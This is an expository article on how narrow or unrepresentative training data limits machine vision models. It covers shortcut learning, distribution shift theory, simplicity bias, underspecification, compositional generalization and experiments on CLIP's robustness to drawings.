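# What narrow training data leaves out of machine vision

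## What it means for training images to be narrow

Machine vision programs take in images and return information about them, such as the name of an object in a photograph, the outline of a tumour on a scan, or the answer to a question about a street scene. Nearly all such programs today are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples are a finite collection of images, so they always leave things out. A collection of holiday photographs, for example, contains many beaches and very few operating theatres. Some omissions do no harm, but others leave the network unable to do something that a person would find trivial, and it can be hard to tell whether the missing images are the cause.

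### From training images to a test score

A neural network for images turns pixel values into an answer through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine which answer a given image produces. To train a classifier, engineers collect images and label each one, for example as "cow" or "camel". They run an image through the network, compare the output with the label, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this millions of times, one image after another. Some models learn instead from captions, the sentences that accompany pictures on web pages.

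A network has two parts. The first and longer part turns pixels into features, which are numbers that represent properties of the image, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel. The second part, the readout, turns those features into an answer. In a classifier, the readout is usually a single layer that weighs each feature for or against each label. In a model that answers questions in words, the readout is an entire language model together with the typed question.

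Before training, engineers set aside a random share of the images as a held-out test set. A good score on it shows that the network has not merely memorised its training images. The score can't show which property of the images the network uses, because a random split gives the test images the same quirks as the training images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the frame, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance on new pictures where position no longer depended on shape.

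At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures favours shape, though any person would choose it. Position was a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut in medical imaging, where a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from some hospitals and poorly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

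"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" notes in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have learned to tell stars from moons by their position, because its design prevents it. The same images can therefore mislead one model and not another, so a failure is rarely due to the data alone.

### The models

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the image, so a corner detector responds to a corner wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, such as an eye and then a face.

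A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes, for each patch, how much weight to give each of the others. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so what it learns depends more on the training data.

CLIP is an image network and a text network trained together to match each image with its caption among many. It can then name objects zero-shot, meaning without training examples for that task. The user supplies captions such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and takes the one that scores highest for the image.

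A generative vision-language model writes its answer in words. It typically has the three parts that *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes: an image encoder, often a vision transformer; a small connector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process; and the language model.

CLIP and the generative models are both vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images together with text. Many generative models also use CLIP's image encoder as their own, so a gap in CLIP's features can pass to every model built on them.

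### Three ways to be narrow

The training distribution is the range of images a model learns from and how often each kind occurs. Coverage is a cruder notion that describes only which kinds of image, and which combinations of features, occur at all. Two well-known collections show the difference. ImageNet holds about 1.3 million training images that people checked and sorted by object. LAION holds hundreds of millions of captioned images that its makers took from the web without that sort of checking. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses automatic classifiers to estimate how many images in each are renditions, meaning drawings, paintings or other depictions that simplify an object's texture. It estimates that renditions make up about 1% of ImageNet and 14% of a version of LAION without duplicates, so both collections cover renditions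 but have different distributions.

A domain is a family of images that share a source or a style. Photographs form one domain and renditions form another, though the border between them is a matter of convention. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted an image as natural if it kept its fine texture, even if it was a high-quality computer render, and they needed a third class for collages and other mixtures. A test image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data contain few or no images of its kind. For a model trained only on photographs, a charcoal sketch of a cow is OOD, but a new photograph of a cow in a meadow is not.

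Sketches are the clearest example of a kind of image that training data can lack. A network trained without any sketches has had no chance to learn that a few lines on white paper can stand for a cow. Whether it can recognize the cow anyway has to be tested, and people have often misjudged the answer because the training data contained sketches after all. This problem, in which a test treats a domain as unseen although the training data include it, is called domain contamination. It partly explains CLIP's reputation for recognizing drawings, since CLIP did noticeably worse on them when Mayilvahanan and colleagues withheld renditions from its training.

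A collection can also contain two things but never show them together. It may have thousands of cows and thousands of beaches but no cow on a beach. Grass then predicts the label "cow" about as well as the cow does, and theorists have used the example of cows and camels to calculate when a learner will come to depend on the background. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that mislabel a cow on a beach, and one that reported a herd of grazing sheep on a green hillside with no animals on it. Adding more images from the same source helps little, because cows usually are on grass and the new images will mostly repeat the pattern. Dataset bias is the usual name for such systematic differences between a collection and the part of the visual world it is meant to represent.

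*OoD-Bench* (2021) gives a mathematical version of the contrast. Diversity shift measures how much the training and test data differ in which feature values occur at all (their support). Correlation shift measures how much the probabilities differ where the supports overlap. Sketches that appear only in the test set are an example of diversity shift. The cow on the beach is an example of correlation shift, at least if one considers only the background, because beaches occur in both sets but with different labels. Real test sets often contain both kinds of shift.

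The last kind of narrowness is in the captions. If a photograph of four cups on a table is captioned "Sunday breakfast", nothing in the text connects the picture with the number four. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces such gaps to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out details that are obvious or irrelevant. Somebody who posts a picture of a crowd in a stadium writes that they are at the game, not that 37 people are standing behind a field. People also don't mention what is absent, such as parrots in a picture of a dog and a cat.

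These kinds of narrowness need different fixes. Someone has to obtain the missing sketches, and find or make photographs of cows in unusual places. The cups only need a better caption for an image already in the collection.

### What a failure can mean

Suppose a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs. Its features may not have registered the extra leg, or they may have registered it but the readout doesn't use that information. It is also possible that the readout can count legs, but a learned expectation that dogs have four overrides what the features contain. All three would produce the same wrong answer, so we can't identify the cause from the answer alone.

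To find out whether the features are there, researchers freeze the network, discard its readout and train a simple new one on the same features, using images in which the shortcut no longer works. If the new readout succeeds, the network already had the information. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this idea to Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that paste land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In one version, every training bird stood on its matching background. The resulting network had the features for telling the birds apart, but the background outweighed them. It scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, and 94% when the background was plain grey, almost the same as a network trained on balanced pictures.

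The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains plenty of birds, so its features may owe little to the narrow pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed something harder to distinguish (a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck). The halves always agreed in training. The networks scored 0% on test pictures where the halves disagreed, because they relied entirely on the easy digit. A new readout still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and clothes. It failed to do so for the cars and trucks, as would be expected if the networks had never properly learned to tell them apart. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training pictures, the cars and trucks became recoverable too, which suggests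 that including a combination very rarely can be much better than leaving it out.

Whether a network learns the intended feature or a shortcut depends on more than the training data. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that ordinary training learns the intended feature only if it is a much less noisy guide to the labels than the shortcut is. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that the network's design and earlier training strongly affected the quality of the features it learned, while training methods designed to prevent reliance on shortcuts improved them little over ordinary training.

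The readout is especially suspect in generative models. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave open VLMs tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The models often scored near chance, although a direct readout of their own image encoders did well. When the researchers retrained one component at a time, retraining the language model helped most, while tuning the prompt helped only a little. A language model can also compensate for poor visual processing. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) impaired the processing of visual features in three VLMs, and the language model largely made up for it. So a VLM's answers, right or wrong, do not prove whether its encoder's features are good.

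A weak readout should cause errors on ordinary and unusual images alike, whereas an expectation causes errors mainly on unusual images, because it happens to be right about ordinary ones. Its errors also tend towards a single predictable answer. To detect an expectation, researchers can edit an image so that the correct answer changes. According to *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a model that relies on the image should then change its answer. It should keep its answer when an edit doesn't affect what is correct.

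For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and edited images, such as a rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones. In 77% of their errors on the edited images, the models gave the usual count. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these scores come from majority votes among 25 viewers, which hide individual mistakes. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for four of them added only 3.8 points.

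Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, combined an edited-image test with a new readout on one small open model. The new readout distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The full model scored 49.71%, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. When the test was repeated with four or five plain rectangles, about which nobody has expectations, the new readout was nearly perfect, but the full model reached only 65.52%. A weak readout probably accounts for part of the full model's trouble with legs, and the expectation of four legs for the rest.

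The new readout in Vo and colleagues' test learned from 5,598 labelled pictures of four- and five-legged mammals, far more help than the full model got, so its success shows that the leg count can be recovered but not that it was ready for use. Interventions inside the model are a useful check because they add no new images. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised accuracy in several model families by masking parts of the image so that the relevant region stood out. Alzahrani and colleagues strengthened the models' attention to the edited parts and gained 3.3 points on average in 14 open models, so some usable evidence was there, but most of the 42-point gap between normal and edited images remained.

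A model's expectations also depend on narrow data. Training photographs and text both lack dogs with five legs, so a model that always answers "four" when asked to count a dog's legs has learned what its training data contained.

### Which evidence answers which question

Theory can establish whether a learner with stated properties must fail on an unseen kind of image or only might. The most direct evidence of cause comes from training the same model twice, once with a kind of image and once without it. If nothing else changed, the missing images explain the difference. Counts of what a training set contains can show whether something was rare and whether models do worse on rarer things, but rarer things are often harder too. Test sets designed to differ from the training data measure how much accuracy falls but don't show why. Tests of single abilities, such as counting or telling left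 from right, can show whether the fault lies in the features, the readout or an expectation, but only if researchers also examine the model's internals or edit the images in pairs. Failures of systems in use establish that a gap has consequences outside the laboratory, but usually too many things change at once to isolate one cause.

Researchers study animals and people who grew up without normal sight to learn whether missing input during a certain stage of development, called a critical period, causes a deficit that later experience cannot repair. They can test the same thing in networks by withholding faces, sharpness or colour early in training and supplying them later. In controlled rearing, the experimenter determines what an animal or a network sees from the start. When a newborn chick and a network get the same limited input and only the chick learns to recognise an object, the images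 cannot fully explain the network's failure.

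## What theory says about images unlike the training set

A training set gives the correct labels only for the images in it. Suppose ten images, each of a cow or a camel, are missing from a training set. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label those ten, so there are 1,024 rules that agree on every training image, and any two of them differ on at least one missing image. For any single missing image, half of the rules give the label "cow" and half give "camel". To label a new image, a learner therefore needs some assumption, such as that images with similar features have the same label. Geirhos and colleagues likewise hold that data cannot replace assumptions. The useful theory is about which assumptions are enough and how much can go wrong without them.

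### Cows, camels and two rules

Suppose that in 1,000 training pictures, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A learner could end up with a rule based on the animal, which is always right, or one based on the background, which answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

| Picture | Training set | Balanced test | Reversed test | Answer of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
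| Cow on grass | 480 | 250 | 20 | cow |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 250 | 480 | camel |
| Camel on sand | 480 | 250 | 20 | camel |
| Camel on grass | 20 | 250 | 480 | cow |

The background rule gets 96% of the 1,000 training pictures right, and it would score about the same on held-out pictures from the same source. It scores 50% on the balanced test, which is no better than chance, and 4% on the reversed test. The scores differ only because each set contains different proportions of the same kinds of pictures.

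Only the 40 exceptions, the cows on sand and the camels on grass, are evidence against the background rule. Without them, both rules score 100% in training, so the data give no reason to choose the animal rule over the background rule, just as the stars and moons gave no reason to choose shape over position. On the balanced test, though, the animal rule still scores 100% and the background rule 50%.

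### Reweighting the training pictures

The change from the training set to either test set is a covariate shift, which means the mix of inputs changes but the right label for any given input stays the same. For example, a cow on sand is still a cow in all three sets. If the training set contains at least a few pictures of every kind, there is a simple correction for a covariate shift.

Let p(x) be the probability of picture x in training and q(x) its probability in the test. The importance weight of a picture is q(x)/p(x). If we multiply each training error by its weight, the average becomes an estimate of the test error, because p(x) cancels:

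p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × error(x) = q(x) × error(x)

Cows on sand make up 2% of the training set and 25% of the balanced test, so each such image gets a weight of 0.25/0.02 = 12.5. Each image of a camel on grass gets the same weight. The background rule's 40 training errors then count as 500 out of 1,000, so its weighted training error is 50%, which matches its error on the balanced test even though we used no test labels to calculate it.

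Without the 40 exceptions, p(x) is zero for a cow on sand. The weight would be 0.25/0, which is undefined, and the training set has no such picture to weight. The weighted training error of the background rule is 0%, although the rule gets half of the balanced test wrong. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, assume that the weights are finite and known. They call their setting "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training samples are few, and distinguish it from prediction where there are none.

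Even when the weights exist, large ones cause trouble because a few pictures then have to stand for hundreds. Sugiyama and colleagues illustrate a remedy, which is to soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve, with test points mostly towards one end of the training range. The average test error was 0.077 when they chose the power with a weighted validation score, and 0.356 when they used an ordinary validation score.

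The same paper notes that if the model can represent the true rule exactly, ordinary training will find it without any weights, given enough data. Large neural networks can represent a great many rules, so they may meet this condition. But the result assumes unlimited data, and it doesn't help with pictures that never occur in training.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Nobody knows p(x) for a real photograph. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore asked for less: a ceiling on a rule's error in a target domain, where the model will be used, given its error in the source domain, where the training data come from. They do not assume that the right labels are the same in both. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, the bound is:

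target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of source images that the rule gets wrong. An engineer can estimate it from a held-out test set.

The divergence measures how much the disagreement between two rules can change from the source domain to the target domain. Any two rules that the learner could have returned disagree on some share of the images in each domain, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares over all possible pairs. Computing it requires images from both domains but no labels.

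The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint rule, the single rule that makes this sum smallest. It is large when no available rule works well on both collections, for example because one labels toy camels "camel" and the other labels them "toy". Training on the source then can't be expected to produce a good rule for the target, however similar the images look. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that even a divergence of zero may not be enough.

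The bound follows from adding three inequalities. First, a rule's target error is at most the target error of the best joint rule plus the share of target images on which the two rules disagree. Second, that share exceeds the share of source images on which they disagree by at most half the divergence. Third, the two rules can disagree on a source image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

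Suppose the learner can return only the animal rule or the background rule. The two rules disagree on 4% of the training distribution and 50% of the balanced test, so half the divergence is 46 points, and λ is zero because the animal rule is always right. The ceiling for the background rule is 4 + 46 + 0 = 50%, which is exactly its error. The ceiling for the animal rule is 46%, although its true error is zero, because the divergence is a worst case over all pairs of rules and doesn't depend on which one the learner picked. Without the 40 exceptions, the ceiling is 50% for both rules, so neither the bound nor the training data distinguishes them.

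For a real network the problem is much worse, because the network could represent so many rules. One of them labels every image "cow", and another labels photographs "cow" and sketches "camel". These two rules agree on every photograph and disagree on every sketch, so half the divergence between photographs and sketches is 100 points. The bound then guarantees only that the error won't exceed 100%, which is true of any network. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. A network trained on photographs may still recognise most sketches, since the bound doesn't depend on which rule training produces.

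The correction for finite samples loosens the bound further. It is 4√[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m], where m is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million images per domain, a modest d of 1,000 and a δ of 5%, this term adds about 68 percentage points to the bound.

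In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) took the existing bounds that looked most usable and evaluated them for deep networks on image classification tasks. All of the bounds were vacuous, meaning they were too loose to guarantee anything, and much of the looseness came from the terms that account for finite samples. Combining the bounds with newer techniques that take the particular data into account improved them greatly. For now, such bounds are more useful for reasoning about what can go wrong than for predicting how well a given model will do on sketches.

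### The learner's own preferences

If the training pictures fit both rules, something else determines which one the network learns. Machine learning researchers call this the inductive bias, the set of assumptions built into a model and its training. It comes from the network's design, the error measure that training reduces, the method of adjusting the weights, and the data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual error measure for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple feature that predicts the label, such as grass.

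Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. It often helps, and several researchers have used it to explain why large networks do well on new images even though they have enough capacity to memorise random labels. It becomes a problem when the simple rule is the wrong one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A very simple rule based on colour separates nearly all of them but fails on polar bears. A rule based on shape would be more complicated but almost perfect.

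Shah and colleagues made artificial data in which each feature is a single number. They called a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, the feature needs four.

They then trained networks on data where one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer matched the labels. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but barely changed when they shuffled all the complex features at once. They found the same pattern with pictures like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, which showed a digit above a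 car or truck. They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer.

In one dataset, Shah and colleagues added noise that, at its default level, limited the simple feature alone to 95% accuracy, while the complex features could still reach 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. So the 40 exceptions make the animal rule more accurate on the training data, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. Averaging several networks didn't solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs designed to cause errors.

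It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it does. Their definition of simplicity counts the pieces of a boundary for features that have already been separated out. Features in a photograph are not separated in advance, so the definition can't be used to show that a patch of green is simpler than a cow, even if that seems obvious. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noting that the earlier work had to rely on partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer, whereas vision models have dozens.

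Balancing the data may not remove the effect either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even when every group is equally common and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others. With equal numbers of cows and camels on every background, a network could still recognize whichever animal is easier to learn more accurately.

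### Equal test scores, different models

Networks share a simplicity bias, but chance also affects which rule a network learns, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The cow and camel example fits this definition if the 40 exceptions are removed, because both rules then score 100%.

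D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model must use the shortcut to get the best possible score on the training distribution. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the image doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse. Something similar would happen with our animals if many were too far away to recognise, because the background would then be the best available clue. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the animal scores just as well on the usual test as one that uses the background, and the only difficulty is that the test can't be used to tell them apart.

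"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tests for underspecification in practice with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

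A larger network, pretrained on some 300 million images before its ImageNet training, did much better on pixelated images (55.5%), but the accuracy of its 30 copies still varied more on altered images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with severely altered contrast and 0.09 points on ordinary images. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test.

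These spreads are small compared with the losses, however. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 copies' scores by 56 points on average, while changing the random seed moved the result by only two or three. Most of the loss was common to all the copies, so the seed can't explain it. But simplicity bias could have pushed all the copies towards the same shortcut even if the data didn't require it, so a small spread is only weak evidence that the training images made the failure unavoidable. D'Amour and colleagues call varying the seed a conservative method because it explores only a few of the models that fit the data.

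One theoretical result concerns a simplified network with a fixed random first layer. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random layers have the same error on the training distribution, yet some small shift of the inputs triples the error of one and barely affects the other.

### When unseen combinations are predictable

So far the theoretical results have been mostly discouraging, but they rest on very few assumptions about how images are formed. If a picture of a camel on grass consists of a camel and some grass, a model that has learned both parts and how they combine should be able to handle the picture without having seen one like it.

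In the simplest imaginable case, a picture is just the sum of an animal part and a background part. Then:

camel on grass = camel on sand + cow on grass − cow on sand

If the effects of animal and ground add together, any three of the four combinations of cow or camel with grass or sand determine the fourth. Cows on grass and camels on sand alone are not enough, because there is no way to tell how much of the difference between them is due to the animal and how much to the ground. The training set has to include both animals and both grounds, and vary at least one while the other stays the same.

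Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a far more general version. They describe an image as f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …). Each z is a list of properties of one component, such as its position, shape, size and colour. Each function φ turns such a list into a picture of that component alone, and the composition function C puts the pictures together. A model that matches f on the training data will also match it on unseen combinations if these main conditions hold:

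- Every setting of each component that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training (compositional support).
- Each component occurs with enough different partners for the training data to reveal all of it (sufficient support). If one shape can cover another, every pixel of the shape behind has to be visible at least once.
- The model is built with the correct composition function C.

There are also technical requirements, such as smoothness and a known starting point, though the experiments worked without knowledge of that point.

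Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on pictures of two coloured shapes, one of which could cover the other. Given the shapes' properties, the models had to produce the picture. In the main training set, one shape stayed at or near a base setting while the other varied. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations, where 1 is perfect, and −0.500 over all combinations, which is worse than always producing the average picture. A network of about the same size with the composition step built in, trained on the same pictures, scored 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 over all combinations. The ordinary network had the capacity for the task, since it scored 0.931 when it trained on random combinations from the full range.

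As expected, the compositional network did worse when the training set broke the conditions. Its overall score fell to 0.895 when some positions of a shape never occurred in training, with the errors concentrated in those positions. The score fell to 0.589 when the two shapes always had such similar settings that one permanently hid parts of the other. But a version with transparency, for which no training set can meet the sufficient-support condition, scored 0.979, so the conditions guarantee success but are not necessary for it. Wiedemer and colleagues also expect that building further assumptions into a model could relax the conditions. For example, a model that treats a shape the same way wherever it appears might cope with missing positions.

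However, the theorem's setting is very different from photograph classification. It covers models that generate a picture from known properties, whereas recognition infers the properties from the picture. It requires a perfect fit to the training data and gives no estimate of how errors grow when the fit is merely good. It also requires the composition function to be known, which is reasonable for shapes that cover each other but much less so for styles, because there is no simple recipe for combining "dog" with "sketch". Partial coverage may not even help in such cases. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) found that adding sketches of some classes to CLIP's training data could slightly lower its accuracy on sketches of the others.

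## Experiments that withhold styles, viewpoints or distortions

Researchers can test whether a network trained only on photographs recognises sketches, which the error bounds could not predict, by training one network with sketches and another without. They have to train both networks from scratch, which takes a lot of computation, so the early experiments used small networks and simple changes to the images.

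### Distortions

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) grouped about a fifth of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained nine copies of ResNet-50, one on ordinary colour pictures and each of the others on pictures with a single kind of change, such as blur, low contrast or noise. They also showed people distorted pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to pick the category.

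The specialised networks beat the human observers by a wide margin on the distortions they were trained on. On other distortions, they sometimes did slightly better than networks trained on ordinary pictures and sometimes did worse. The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

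To test whether training on many distortions teaches a network to ignore new ones, Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, one on every distortion except uniform noise and the other on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each network reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image in its training data, but only 11 to 14% on the noise it had not seen. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%. A lack of capacity can't explain the failure, since the same design can handle either noise after training on it.

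The missing images don't fully explain the networks' errors, though. People had never seen many of these exact distortions either, yet they were more robust than three standard ImageNet networks on nearly all of the twelve distortions in the human tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people have a lifetime of experience with rain, fog and dusk, but it suggests that a different learner could have learned more from the eight distortions than ResNet-50 did. Researchers still use the images and the roughly 83,000 human responses, for example in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026).

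### Viewpoints and other combinations

Salt-and-pepper noise is entirely new to a network trained without it. A new combination of familiar things should be easier to handle. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, asked whether a network trained on images of one car only from the front, and another only from the side, would recognise the first car from the side.

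The researchers rendered 15,000 realistic street scenes showing five car models from five ranges of angles, which gives 25 combinations. They reserved five combinations for testing, with each car model and each range of angles appearing exactly once, and trained networks on different numbers of the remaining 20. The total number of training images stayed the same, so a network that saw more combinations saw fewer images of each. The networks had to identify both the car model and the range of angles.

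Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on the reserved ones and somewhat worse on familiar ones. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. Madan and colleagues also checked that the gain didn't come merely from training angles being closer to the test angles.

The network's design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the car and one for the angle, did much better on the reserved combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. The shared network was slightly better on familiar combinations. Both designs learned from the same images, so the missing combinations only partly explain the shared network's errors. Madan and colleagues suggest that a unit for recognising a car should respond to it equally from every angle, while a unit for judging the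 angle should respond equally to every car, so no unit can do both. They scored how far the units in each network had specialised in this way, and networks with higher scores generalised better. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the advantage of the separate networks.

Madan and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, whereas Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and the variety separately in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Their pictures had two labelled properties, such as shape and colour, and during training each value of one property appeared with only some values of the other. When each property had three values and each value appeared with only two values of the other, ResNet-50 was nearly perfect on the familiar combinations but lost much of its accuracy on the rest. Its recognition of coloured digits, for example, fell by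 around 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy held up fairly well on at least one property, such as the orientation of a shape, where it fell by only 3%.

Quadrupling the number of images barely helped. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. But this test used k = 1, so each colour always came with the same shape. A network could then infer the colour from the shape, just as it could identify the stars and moons by their position, and more pictures of the same three combinations would not correct this. A larger collection from the web would also add some new combinations, though perhaps not many, since Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of nouns and adjectives never occur in a 400-million-image version of LAION. Even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent.

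Adding combinations helped. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases as the share of possible combinations in the training set grows. They trained a new readout on all combinations to see what the features contained.

| Combinations seen in training | Accuracy of the new readout | Accuracy of the original network on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% |
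| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features already contain the right information, but a readout trained only on familiar combinations misclassifies new ones. In the last phase, the features have become nearly additive, so those of a red square are close to the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part, like animal and background in the simplest theoretical case. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are exactly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a readout that classifies all the rest correctly. However, their networks learned nearly additive features only after training on more than three-quarters of the combinations.

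These figures probably overstate how well the networks generalise. The researchers chose the version of each network that scored best on the test itself, and they varied only two labelled properties, while a photograph has many. Replacing ResNet-50 with a vision transformer didn't improve generalisation.

Pretraining on a large collection helped but did not remove the need for variety. Uselis and colleagues froze CLIP and DINOv2, an image network that learned without captions, and trained new readouts on some of the combinations. On the unseen combinations, both models beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and both still improved as the readout's training set included more combinations. CLIP's features were best for colour and DINOv2's for properties such as shape and orientation.

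### Which part of the data makes CLIP robust

CLIP did far better than ImageNet classifiers on drawings and other unusual images, which made the effect of variety in training data a practical question. It differed from them in the amount of data, the use of captions instead of labels, the training objective and the images themselves, and any of these could have made it more robust.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested possible explanations for CLIP's large gains in robustness one at a time. To separate the effect of captions from that of images, they used ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet pictures with text such as their original titles and tags. Switching from ImageNet pictures to YFCC, a collection of captioned images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, changed robustness substantially.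 They concluded that the choice of training distribution explains most of the gains, and that the size of the training set, the captions and the training objective contribute little or nothing.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences from other models made it robust. Even if the training images are responsible, Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of them matters. A large collection might contain photographs varied enough for the network to learn features that also work on drawings, or it might contain many drawings.

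In *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's accuracy depended on having seen near-copies of test images. From 200 million training images, they removed the roughly 12 million that closely resembled images in six test sets, then trained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so the near-copies had contributed little.

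This rules out sample contamination, the presence of test images or near-duplicates of them in the training data, but not domain contamination, the presence of other images in the same style. Suppose a test includes a pencil drawing of a violin. Even if that drawing is deleted from the training data, thousands of pencil drawings of other objects may remain, and a network can learn from them how pencil drawings depict objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later estimated that the 2023 pruning had reduced the share of renditions only from 13.9% to 11.8%, and even on a strict count at least 11 million remained.

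### CLIP without drawings

To train CLIP without renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first needed a program to find them among 200 million images. One person labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and the researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of them, using the image encoder of a large existing CLIP model. They set the threshold so high that 98% of the images accepted as natural in a validation set were natural. At that setting the filter found only 41% of the natural images, but for this purpose it was better to lose many photographs than to let drawings through.

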